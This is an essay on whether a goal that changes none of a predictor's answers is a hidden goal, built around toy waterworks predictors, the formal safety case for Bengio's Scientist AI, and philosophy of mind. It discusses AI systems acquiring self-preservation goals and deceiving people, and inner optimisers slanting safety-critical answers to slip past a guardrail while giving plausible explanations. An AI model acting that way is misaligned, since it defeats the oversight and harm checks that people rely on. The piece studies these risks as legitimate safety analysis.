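# Whether a goal that changes no answer on any query counts as a hidden goal

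## Background: how predictors with the same accuracy can differ

A predictor is a system that takes a question and returns a probability. A weather model that gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and a neural network that takes a scan and returns the chance of a tumour are both predictors. A query is one such question together with its context. The answer is usually written Q(y | x), the probability that statement y is true given x. For the scan, y is "the patient has a tumour" and x is the image.

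What counts as the right answer depends on what the predictor has to go on. Suppose half of all waterworks pumps of a certain age have a fault. Before looking at one of them, an engineer puts the chance of a fault at 0.5, and this starting probability is the prior. Now a warning lamp comes on. The lamp lights on 70% of faulty pumps and on 30% of sound ones, so Bayes' rule gives

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

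The prior and the data together fully determine this probability, which is called the posterior. An answer that is honest in this sense can't be slanted, but it can still mislead, because the pump may turn out to be sound.

Some researchers want a very capable predictor that only predicts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose one, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They worry that AI systems built to plan and act may pick up goals nobody gave them, such as self-preservation, and deceive people in pursuit of those goals. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that current training gives models such goals both when they learn to imitate people and when they learn to please them. Scientist AI would instead approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements about the world, and no part of its training would depend on the effects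 of its answers. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that blocks another system's action when the predicted harm is too high. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, an overview from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, compare the ideal to the law of gravity, which pulls an apple down the same way no matter who is asleep under the tree. When Bengio gave the interview, even a rough first version was still only planned.

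The training objective has a single best solution, the posterior, and part of the safety case argues that this leaves no room for a hidden goal. But the posterior only specifies which answers a predictor should give, not the mechanism that produces them.

### Functions and programs

In mathematics, a function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, like a table that may be infinitely long. A program is a procedure for filling in the table. To double a whole number, a program can add the number to itself, multiply it by two, or start at the number and count up that many steps. All three programs compute the same function, so nobody could tell them apart from the results alone, although the counting program would be very slow on large numbers.

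Neural networks with the same outputs can also differ internally. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) but leaves every output the same. A layer of 1,000 units has 1000! such orderings, a number with more than 2,500 digits. Reordering is a trivial difference, but according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), many distinct networks also reach equivalent performance on a training objective with different internal mechanisms. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of one network therefore describes only one of many possible networks, and another training run could have produced one that works differently inside.

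Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalize Scientist AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They define a Predictor as a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each query in a fixed family. The function has no memory, so its answer to a query doesn't depend on earlier ones. Two networks that give the same answers across the whole family are therefore the same Predictor, even if their internal computations differ. Bengio and colleagues also note that many different programs can implement the same causal model, and they list among the remaining concerns an "inner optimizer", a search process in the network's weights that training produced unintentionally.

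### Four toy predictors

Suppose a town's waterworks gives a predictor three queries: whether the pump is faulty, whether the town will lose water pressure tonight, and whether opening the spillway now would flood the lower road. The honest answer to the first is 0.7, from the calculation above. Suppose the honest answers to the second and third are 0.2 and 0.9.

Predictor 1 computes the three posteriors and returns them.

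Predictor 2 computes the same posteriors in the same way and answers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9. Before answering, it also lists the ways the coming week might go, ranks them from fullest reservoir to emptiest, and discards the ranking. Programmers would call this dead code, because it runs but nothing uses the result. The ranking is an *unused goal*, a goal that is represented inside the predictor but could be removed without changing any answer.

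Predictor 3 takes a detour through a score. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives probability q receives ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. Both numbers are negative, and closer to zero is better. Confident mistakes are expensive: someone who gives 0.01 to an event that then happens scores −4.6. Predictor 3 estimates that the pump is faulty with probability 0.7, works out the expected score of each answer it could give, and returns the answer that scores best. For the pump, the expected score is

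S(q) = 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q).

| Candidate answer q | Expected score S(q) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 |
| 0.6 | −0.632 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 |
| 0.8 | −0.639 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 |

The peak is at 0.7, and calculus confirms that it lies there exactly. The slope of S is 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q). It equals zero when 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q, which gives q = 0.7, and since the slope falls all the way from q = 0 to q = 1, there is no other peak. The same algebra works with any probability p in place of 0.7, so Predictor 3 also returns 0.2 and 0.9 for the other queries. (This assumes that the answer has no influence on the event. If the engineers repair the pump because of the forecast, the sum is a different one.)

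Maximising the score is a *used goal* because it takes part in computing the answers, although Predictor 1 reaches the same answers without it. Predictor 3 also fits the well-known definition of an optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019): a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Hubinger and colleagues stress that this definition concerns internal structure, not behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Similarly, engineers might have trained Predictor 1 on the log score and ended up with a network that maximises nothing when it runs.

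Predictor 4 returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.05. It is a *divergent predictor* because at least one of its answers differs from the honest one. If the waterworks blocks every action with more than a 10% chance of harm, the spillway stays shut under Predictor 1 but can be opened under Predictor 4. The 0.05 could come from a goal that a flooded road would serve, but it could equally come from a bad approximation or a gap in what the network learned. The number alone is not enough to tell which.

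### Two readings of "changes no answer"

That the goal changes no answer is more plainly true of Predictor 2 than of Predictor 3. Predictor 2 still returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9 if we delete the lines that rank the futures, or if we reverse the ranking so that an empty reservoir comes first.

Predictor 3 stops working if its score is removed. It can no longer choose between numbers, so it returns nothing, or whatever number happens to come first. Changing the goal also changes its answers. Suppose the score were q when the event happened and 1 − q when it did not. For the pump, the expected score would be 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. With this score, Predictor 3 would answer 1, 0 and 1.

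The phrase "changes no answer on any query" has two readings. On the deletion reading, it means that removing the goal from this predictor, while leaving everything else alone, would not change its answers. On the replacement reading, it means that a goal-free predictor would have given the same answers.

| | Answers | Goal inside | After deleting the goal | Same answers as goal-free Predictor 1? |
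|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 | none | nothing to delete | it is Predictor 1 |
| Predictor 2 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 | a ranking of futures, discarded | 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 | yes |
| Predictor 3 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 | the log score, maximised for each answer | no usable answers | yes |
| Predictor 4 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 | perhaps | depends on the source of the 0.05 | no |

Predictor 3's answer comes out of its search, so its goal is not idle, even though the search only finds again the estimate of 0.7 that was there before it began. The search is wasteful, and the program could be rewritten to send the estimate straight to the output, but it would then be Predictor 1.

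The replacement reading also needs a fixed standard to compare predictors against. A printed card with the numbers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.05 on it has no goals, yet it matches Predictor 4 perfectly, and some such card could match any finite list of answers. The interesting claim is therefore that a predictor with a goal gives the same answers as the *honest* goal-free predictor. This is true of Predictors 2 and 3 but not of Predictor 4.

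An argument that starts from the uniqueness of the best answers can deliver the replacement reading at most. It can tell the waterworks that Predictor 3's answers are as good as Predictor 1's. It can't show that the goal in Predictor 3 does no work, and it has no bearing on whether a ranking like Predictor 2's is there at all. (Whether the ranking or the log score deserves the name "goal" in the first place is a separate dispute.)

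### Four meanings of "every query"

With three queries, "the same answer to every query" is clear enough. For a real system the phrase could cover four very different things.

The narrowest set of queries on which to compare predictors is the training data. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to walk through mazes to a door, where every door in training is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the two objectives lead the agent to different places.

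When predictors are said to agree on tested queries, this usually means that they have similar accuracy, not that they give identical answers. Two classifiers that each get 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right can disagree on as many as 200 if they make their mistakes on different cases. Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) gives a standard definition of the "Rashomon set" as every model whose error rate on the test data exceeds a reference model's by at most a chosen tolerance ε. Models in this set can still give different predictions for an individual case.

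The differences also extend beyond the test data. In 2022 D'Amour and colleagues showed that a single training pipeline can yield predictors that score equivalently on held-out data (examples kept back from training) but behave differently under stress tests. This problem is called underspecification. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes it as many qualitatively different explanations being consistent with the data. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) builds on the 2022 result and looks for the smallest stress test that can distinguish two candidates. In the toy case, Predictors 1 and 4 score exactly the same on a test made up of the pump query and the pressure query, even with ε set to zero.

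This research is good evidence that predictors can do equally well on a test and still differ. It is less directly relevant to *same-answer predictors*, which give the same answer to every possible query, because most of it concerns models whose answers differ on some queries.

In the third meaning, "same-answer" covers the whole *query family*, the full set of questions that a predictor can be asked. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues limit the family to queries of bounded length, but that still leaves far too many for any laboratory to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10^94 strings of just twenty pieces, and if only one in a billion billion of them made sense, 10^76 would remain. The uniqueness requirement still uses this meaning, since it requires that the training objective reach its minimum only when the predictor matches the posterior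 on every query in the family. "Same-answer" has this meaning from here on.

The widest meaning covers everything about a predictor that anyone can physically observe. Predictor 2 uses time and electricity to rank futures. Predictor 3 tries out candidate values of q, and an engineer with a stopwatch might notice the delay. An engineer who opened up the machine would also find different code or different weights. None of this appears in the table of answers, so two predictors can give the same answer to every query in the family and still be easy to tell apart by observing the machines.

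Accuracy on a test cannot rule out Predictor 4, and even perfect agreement across the family cannot rule out Predictors 2 and 3. The first question to settle with evidence is whether a goal like theirs, in a system that answers every query honestly, is a hidden goal in any sense that should worry the people who rely on it. The second is whether such a goal could still affect the world without changing an answer.

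## What the uniqueness proof covers

Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "now very confident" that people can build AI systems without "hidden goals, hidden agendas". LawZero used the phrase "no hidden agenda" when it announced the formal safety case for Scientist AI. That case, a 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, consists of two claims. The first is that training aims at a single set of answers, and the second is that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor before it reaches them. Both claims are about answers, so neither can show that a network contains no goal.

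### One best set of answers

Bengio and colleagues' training objective, J, assigns every Predictor a number, and lower is better. The uniqueness requirement is that only the posterior has J = 0. This is a requirement, not a theorem, so whoever builds a Scientist AI has to find an objective that satisfies it.

The log score shows how one can. Where the honest probability is p, a predictor that answers q loses on average

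D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

compared with one that answers p. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its unit here is the nat. Answering 0.9 instead of 0.7 for the pump costs 0.15 nats, which is the difference between the scores −0.611 and −0.765 in the earlier table. D is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

Now give every query a positive weight, multiply each cost by its weight, and let J be the sum. A sum of terms that are never negative is zero only if all of them are zero. So J is zero only for the Predictor that answers every query honestly, and that is the whole proof. With equal weights on the three waterworks queries, Predictors 1, 2 and 3 have J = 0. Predictor 4 has J = 0.79 because of its 0.05. (Nobody can look up p for a hard question, so real training can't compute this J directly. The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI suggests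 objectives that need only the prior and the fit to the data, and that also reach their minimum at the posterior.)

The proof works only if every query has some weight. An ordinary training set gives weight only to the questions in it, so the underspecification described earlier returns. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* discusses this problem for question-answering systems that learn from historical data.

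The uniqueness proof also requires that the honest answer exist. For example, someone might ask whether the road will flood if the spillway is fully open and fully shut at the same moment. A conditional probability is the probability of both things together divided by the probability of the condition. Here that is zero divided by zero, so any number would fit. The 2025 proposal treats this as a real vulnerability, because a hidden process could choose the number to influence people, and recommends excluding contradictory questions. Bengio and colleagues likewise call the posterior unique only where the prior gives the condition and the data together a positive probability.

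### Danger depends on the answers

The formal case also needs a definition of danger. The designers name a harmful event H, such as a flood on the lower road. A scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, controls which queries it receives and which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold runs a check called the guardrail. It queries the Predictor for how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of H compared with releasing nothing, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold.

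A Predictor's residual risk is the amount by which running it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H, compared with a system that never answers. Suppose the flood has a probability of 1% if the system stays silent and 3% if the guarded Predictor runs. The log-odds are ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 and ln(0.03/0.97) = −3.48, so the residual risk is 1.12. If the designers have set the limit at 0.5, this Predictor is dangerous. Both probabilities come from the honest posterior, so "dangerous" means that the Predictor raises the log-odds of harm past the limit under that posterior, whatever then happens in the real town.

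This calculation depends on a Predictor's answers, not on how it arrives at them. If two programs give the same answer to every query in the family, J is equal for both. The guardrail also withholds the same answers from both, because it uses the Predictor's own harm estimates, which are themselves answers. The released answers are then identical, and so is the residual risk. Any theorem about J and danger therefore holds for both programs or for neither, so it can't distinguish between Predictors 1, 2 and 3.

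Bengio and colleagues similarly allow that a Predictor may implicitly "know" things in its hidden layers that its answers never reveal, and they note that this doesn't violate their condition against overconfident answers. An unused goal must also be compatible with that condition.

Predictors that give honest answers also share any danger those answers carry. The guardrail checks releases one at a time, so small risks can add up. If each release adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a flood and the effects simply accumulate, 200 releases add 2, which raises the probability from 1% to about 7%. The paper separately assumes that a guarded deployment of the posterior stays under the limit.

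### One function, many sets of weights

Two hidden units are enough to illustrate the other ways, besides the reordering described earlier, to change a network's weights without changing its answers. Let x be 1 when the pump's warning lamp is on and −1 when it is off. The honest probability of a fault is 0.7 with the lamp on and, by the same use of Bayes' rule, 0.3 with it off. Each hidden unit multiplies x by an incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network multiplies each unit's output by an outgoing weight, adds the products to get z, and returns 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

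| Version | Unit 1: weight in, weight out | Unit 2: weight in, weight out | Extra branch | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0.847 | −1, −0.847 | none | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Units swapped | −1, −0.847 | 1, 0.847 | none | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Unit 1 rescaled | 2, 0.4235 | −1, −0.847 | none | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Branch added | 1, 0.847 | −1, −0.847 | any computation, times 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

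Rescaling works because doubling the incoming weight doubles the unit's output, and halving the outgoing weight cancels the change. Any positive factor would do, so even this tiny network has infinitely many equivalent versions. The added branch can compute anything. If it ranked next week's futures by how full they leave the reservoir, the network would be a neural-network version of Predictor 2.

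J is the same in every row, but the next training step may differ. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to how strongly the output depends on it. Suppose a training example with the lamp on has a target slightly above the current answer. To a first approximation, one small step raises z in proportion to the sum of the squared sensitivities. This sum is 1² + 0.847² = 1.72 for the original network and 2² + 0.4235² = 4.18 for the rescaled one, so the same example moves the rescaled network's answer about 2.4 times as far.

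Bengio and colleagues describe training as a sequence of Predictors in which the current one determines the probabilities for the next. In a real network, those probabilities depend on the weights, not just on the current answers. Their main theorem still holds, because it uses only the probability of each set of answers at each step. But two networks that give the same answers now can give different ones after further training.

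### Close to the minimum

Real training stops before J reaches zero, and how much a small J guarantees depends on the weights of the queries. Suppose the honest answer to some query is 0.01 and the Predictor answers 0.99. The penalty for this large error is 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5 nats, but if the query has a training weight of one billionth, the error adds only 4.5 billionths of a nat to J. If the honest answer to every other query were 0.5, a Predictor that got this query right but answered 0.50005 to all the others would have about the same J.

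Reporting 0.01 when the honest probability is 0.99 incurs exactly the same penalty as the reverse. For a guardrail, it is the worse mistake because it makes a near-certain harm look unlikely.

Bengio and colleagues require the training objective to give the safety queries a non-negligible weight, but only as a group. If the group has 1% of the total weight and contains ten million queries, the average query has a weight of one billionth. Ten thousand reversed answers would then add 0.000045 nats to J. If the honest answer to a query of average weight is 0.99, J alone can guarantee that the Predictor answers above 0.5 only if J is below about 0.64 billionths of a nat.

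As J goes to zero, every answer still converges to the honest one. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues offer this as a fallback, saying that with enough computation the guarded Predictor becomes as safe as the guarded posterior. But the answer to a query with a tiny weight may converge very late. Their accuracy argument assumes convergence on the queries that people are likely to put to the deployed system, and they say that after any finite amount of training, some rare queries may still have overconfident answers. Networks generalise from one question to another, so a reversed answer may seldom persist in isolation. How much this helps is an empirical question that the uniqueness proof doesn't cover.

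### Training without feedback from consequences

The safety half of the case is meant for these imperfect Predictors. The difficulty, according to Fornasiere and colleagues, is that a network might acquire coherent goals during training, even though neither the randomly initialised network nor the posterior it is training towards has any.

Their main safeguard is *consequence-invariant training*, in which no signal rewards or selects a Predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. Training may penalise a Predictor for giving the spillway flood a probability of 0.05 when the posterior gives it 0.9, but it must not favour a version of the network because fewer floods followed its forecasts. Engineers also must not deploy several versions for a month and keep the one with the smallest forecasting errors, because a Predictor can reduce its errors by making the town easier to predict. *Disentangling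 Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), a talk on the same programme, extends the ban to anticipated effects, so training also must not reward a Predictor for expected reductions in its future errors.

The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, which a guardrail has to do routinely. Engineers may also record what happened after deployment and add it as ordinary observations to the data for a later training run.

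Bengio and colleagues express the idea as a symmetry. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every relabelling of the future that leaves the past and the prior's probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. In one of their examples, a marker moves along a number line one step at a time, and the published probability of a step to the right becomes the true probability, within limits. Swapping left and right turns position 5 into position −5. If an invariant Predictor pulls the marker towards 5 on one side of the line, it must pull equally hard towards −5 on the other, so it can't draw the marker to 5 from every position. It could still draw the marker to 0 from every position, as they acknowledge, because 0 is its own mirror image.

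This definition, too, concerns only inputs and outputs. The paper proves that the posterior satisfies it, so every program that computes the posterior does too, including Predictor 2 with its ranking of futures and Predictor 3 with its score. A program that answers 0.5 to everything also satisfies it. Consequence-invariant training removes one cause of goals, rewards for outcomes. That is a good reason to expect fewer goals, since such rewards are the obvious way for a network to acquire a preference about the world. But the training doesn't test for goals that arise in some other way.

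### Loss bands and the safety bound

The central theorem combines this restriction on training with a counting argument. The argument groups all Predictors by their value of J into narrow *loss bands*, so that the members of each band are about equally far from the posterior. Under the distribution that random initialisation produces, some fraction of the Predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions.

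Training can raise the fraction. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger it can become, in any band and at any step. The theorem then says:

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof is short. In any band, the trained Predictor's chance of being dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over bands can't be higher. If at most 3 in a million Predictors in any band start out dangerous, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 20, the bound is 6 in 100,000. If training can multiply it by a million, the bound is 3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

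Everything therefore depends on the two numbers. (Unused goals don't affect either of them. If every network that training produced had a branch like the one in the table, multiplied by zero, the bound would be the same.)

The argument that R_shell is small starts from the premise that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made each of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000). Bengio makes the same kind of estimate for Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about a hundred moves, random play wins with probability about 10^(−200).

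These figures depend almost entirely on treating errors as independent. Suppose one Predictor in a million gives far too low a probability to the general statement that isolating a depressed person is harmful. That single error could produce thousands of wrong verdicts, and R_shell would then be nearer to one in a million than to 10^(−20,000). Similarly, a Go program finds a hundred good moves in a row for one reason, which is that it searches for them. The paper says that the theorem doesn't assume independence, that the 1% is only illustrative, and that broad errors usually move a Predictor into a different loss band. This last point is plausible for errors that affect many heavily weighted queries, but much less so for errors confined to queries with weights of a billionth.

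An appendix offers a more careful version, in which the dangerous fraction of a band is at most

exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ).

Here d is roughly the number of ways in which Predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how strongly this variety makes harmful patterns rare. N is the number of harmful patterns. K_μ allows for a starting distribution that makes them more likely, and K allows for the chance that something the optimiser responds to, such as the size of a gradient, happens to lead it towards them. If dΨ = 1,000 and the other terms add up to 50, the bound is e^(−950). But Bengio and colleagues warn that Ψ can shrink if the harmful errors lie in directions where J hardly changes, as reversed answers on lightly weighted queries do.

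The argument about C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing to the dangerous Predictors, so it could concentrate on them only by accident. This is reasonable, but such accidents are hard to bound in advance. Even the starting fraction is hard to measure, because random initialisation almost never produces a network with a low J. According to the paper, neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claimed value by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but a failed search would not prove the claim.

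*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note on an earlier harm bound from the same group, asks whether anyone can check the premise of such a guarantee without already having what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The earlier bound's premise was that the system's hypotheses include the true theory of the world. The same question applies to C_bad, since measuring it would require a reliable way to recognise dangerous Predictors.

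| Statement | Status in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| J has the posterior as its only minimum | design requirement |
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | proved from the definitions |
| A ban on rewards for consequences gives the formal symmetry | open; the exact relationship is future work |
| Danger is at most C_bad × R_shell | proved, if a finite C_bad exists |
| R_shell is small | argued from the rarity of coordinated errors |
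| C_bad is small | argued from the lack of a signal |
| The guarded posterior stays under the risk limit | assumed |
| Training approaches the posterior on deployment queries | assumed |

### Goals inside hypotheses

The goals discussed so far are part of the program that computes the answers. Goals can also appear in what the program reasons about. A Bayesian posterior averages over many hypotheses about how the world works, and some of these describe agents. A decent model of the waterworks includes residents who want water. A stranger hypothesis might be that a schemer produced all the data and has plans for the future.

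The 2025 proposal argues that the prior will keep hypotheses with hidden agendas rare. Each additional bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" divide it by 2^10 = 1,024. Such instructions would usually also change the hypothesis's predictions, and a worse fit to the data lowers its probability further.

If the goal is idle, meaning that it influences nothing, only the first of these penalties applies. Let hypothesis A be a good account of the waterworks, and let A* be the same account plus ten bits that give the pump an idle wish for a full reservoir. The two make identical predictions, so Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same factor after every observation. A therefore stays exactly 1,024 times as probable as A*, and no amount of data can get rid of A*.

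But A* makes no difference to the answer. Suppose A and A* together have a posterior probability of 0.6 and both give a pressure failure a chance of 0.8, while a rival hypothesis has the remaining 0.4 and gives it a chance of 0.3. The averaged answer is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. A*'s share of this is about 0.0006. If we remove the wish, A* becomes A, its share goes to A, and the answer is still 0.6.

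A hypothesis whose schemer acts can change the answer. If it fits the past as well as A but predicts something different for tomorrow, it shifts the average in proportion to its weight. That shift is part of the honest answer, because the posterior is honest by definition. The posterior can contain a model of a schemer without being a schemer itself. Bengio and colleagues add that such a hypothesis should generally make the guardrail more cautious, because an accurate description of a malicious agent also predicts the damage the agent would do.

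The factor of 1,024 applies to hypotheses, not to the weights of the network that approximates their average. A network can give negligible probability to every hypothesis with a hidden agenda and still contain an unused goal of its own, in a branch whose output is multiplied by zero. Training may also favor networks that perform simple computations. That would be a separate reason to expect few unused goals, but it would not follow from the uniqueness of the posterior.

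### Inner optimisers

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and discuss it under the heading of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has internally worked out when its answers need not reflect it. In Scientist AI, a component called the Explainer proposes statements in ordinary language that might account for an answer, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. People can read these statements, but Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might have non-verbal internal representations that never appear in them, and that an inner optimiser in the weights could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Bengio says in his talk that the approach doesn't fully solve the problem, because the system might know something and not reveal it. Fornasiere and colleagues also acknowledge that the part that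 estimates probabilities could have "unstated implicit preferences", and expect the explanations to make these preferences harder to hide.

They reply that an inner optimiser can be dangerous in only two ways. Its agency could show up in the explanations, where auditors can find it, or it could give a coordinated series of wrong answers to safety queries, which the bound is supposed to make improbable.

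Same-answer predictors give no wrong answers, which rules out the second possibility for them without using the bound. Predictor 3 contains an optimiser on any reading, and its residual risk is the same as Predictor 1's. The reply therefore succeeds against goals that leave every answer honest, provided that a network can do harm only through its answers. The definition of danger assumes this, because it varies only what the system releases. Against divergent predictors, the reply is only as strong as the argument that C_bad and R_shell are small.

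The explanations are unlikely to reveal an unused goal. The Explainer looks for statements that help account for an answer, and Predictor 2's ranking of futures doesn't help account for any of its answers. Auditors could read every explanation and find only statements about pumps, lamps and water levels.

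## Whether something without effect on behaviour can be a goal

Before it answers, Predictor 2 ranks possible futures for the coming week by how full they leave the reservoir, then discards the ranking. Whether the ranking is a goal depends on what a goal is, which philosophers dispute. One camp thinks having a goal means behaving, or being ready to behave, in a certain way. Another thinks a goal is an inner state that helps cause behaviour. On most accounts in both camps, the ranking is not a goal, though for different reasons. Philosophers disagree much more about Predictor 3's log score, which does help produce the answers.

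### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), compared states of mind to brittleness. For Ryle, a glass's brittleness is just the fact that it breaks easily when hit. The philosopher Ned Block explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that brittleness in this sense doesn't cause the breaking. Wanting a full reservoir would likewise be a tendency to do things like shut valves and complain about dry weather. Predictor 2 has no such tendencies. It gives the same answer as Predictor 1 to every query, so on Ryle's view the two have the same goals, if they have any.

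Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a more flexible version of this idea. Someone playing against a chess computer can ignore its circuits, assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and predict that it will play the best move. Dennett holds that if this is the most useful way to predict a system, the system really has those beliefs and desires, and it makes no sense to ask whether they are also "in there". He excluded cases where attributing a desire adds nothing to our predictions. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is would fit its behaviour, but we could already predict that it would stay put.

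Attributing a desire for a good log score to an honest predictor is almost as uninformative as attributing a desire to a lectern. We can use that desire to predict that it will answer 0.7 for the pump, but finding the best-scoring answer requires working out the posterior, which an honest predictor reports anyway. Attributing a desire for a full reservoir to Predictor 2 is even less useful for predicting its answers. If anything, it would lead us to expect exaggerated flood warnings, since these would keep the spillway shut, but Predictor 2 doesn't exaggerate.

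A standard objection to behavioural accounts comes from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, who noticed that a desire doesn't lead to any particular behaviour by itself. In Block's example, someone who wants an ice cream cone will take one only if they know what it is and don't mind owing a favour in return. Similarly, a predictor that preferred full reservoirs might answer every query honestly because it estimated that honesty kept reservoirs full. Dennett can fairly reply that we attribute beliefs and desires as a package and test the package against behaviour, but many packages can fit the same behaviour.

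### Goals as inner causes

David Lewis compared everyday psychology to a detective's account of a crime. The detective first describes what X, Y and Z each did, and later finds out which people fit the descriptions. Everyday psychology similarly describes a desire by what it does. A desire for something, together with beliefs about how to get it, leads to attempts to get it. For Lewis, a desire is whichever inner state does this. His account is a form of functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states.

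Predictor 3's score and the estimate that the pump is faulty with probability 0.7 together determine which number the predictor outputs. Predictor 2's ranking has no causal role, so a functionalist would normally deny that it is a desire.

But Lewis made an exception for unusual individuals. He imagined a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers, but never groan. Lewis held that the man is still in pain, because he is in the state that has the usual effects of pain in other people. Suppose the waterworks has a hundred networks that operate valves, and in ninety-nine of them a certain circuit ranks futures and chooses the settings. Engineers turn the last one into Predictor 2 by cutting the circuit's output. On Lewis's reasoning, its ranking could reasonably count as a goal. If Predictor 2 were one of a kind, there would be no other networks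 to compare it with.

Jerry Fodor thought that a system desires something only if it has an inner representation of that thing and the representation helps produce its behaviour in the right way. The representation alone isn't enough, because the same one can occur in a belief or a fear. Predictor 2 represents a full reservoir and puts it at the top of a list, but this representation plays no part in producing its answers.

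Fred Dretske also required that a desire play a role in learning. A hungry rat keeps pressing a lever because pressing it has brought food, and Dretske held that the rat's desire for food is the inner state that makes food work as a reward. By this standard, Predictor 2 could desire a full reservoir only if full reservoirs could reinforce what it does, but nothing that happens at the reservoir strengthens or weakens anything inside it. Consequence-invariant training would therefore block the usual way a desire about the town forms.

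### Pain without groans

Hilary Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* (1965) describes a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain as badly as anyone but have trained themselves never to wince or scream. They admit to being in pain, but only in pleasant, even voices. Their successors, the super-super-spartans, pretend not to know what pain is. It seems perfectly possible that these people are in agony, yet if pain were a pattern of behaviour, they would have no pain.

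Putnam anticipated the behaviourist objection that nobody could ever test this, and replied that only tests based on watching behaviour are ruled out. Suppose scientists discovered that human brains give off waves that a simple code translates into the person's unspoken thoughts, and that the same code worked on the super-super-spartans. Waves that decode into coherent English are very unlikely to be a coincidence, whereas a spike on a brain recording could have almost any cause. Putnam allowed that further evidence could overturn the finding. For example, a second kind of wave, which only super-super-spartans gave off, might decode into gloating about how well they were fooling everybody with the first.

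A behaviourist might also complain that Putnam had changed the meaning of "pain". Putnam answered with the history of polio. After the virus was discovered, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms had turned out not to have polio. The doctors had learned more about the disease without redefining it.

A functionalist can accept this, because a super-super-spartan's pain has plenty of effects. It makes him think of screaming and of the disgrace to his family, and it takes willpower to hide. But nothing in Predictor 2 reads the ranking, so nothing has to suppress it. Putnam's example is good evidence that a suppressed goal can exist, but not that a goal can exist without doing anything.

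Galen Strawson argues in *Mental Reality* that experience is what makes something a mind. The book describes the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that can't move and have no disposition to move. They hope for sun and are disappointed when it rains, and Strawson concludes that a desire needs no link to behaviour. A behaviourist can ask what makes this a hope for sun rather than for rain. A functionalist can point out that the hope still has effects inside the creature, such as pleasure at a clear sky.

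But the Weather Watchers help the case for an unused goal in a predictor only if the predictor has experiences. Strawson defines mental beings as those that have, or are capable of having, experiences, and holds that only they have mental properties. He says he is expounding an intuition, not arguing for it. If there is nothing it is like to be Predictor 2, then on this definition it has no desires, used or unused.

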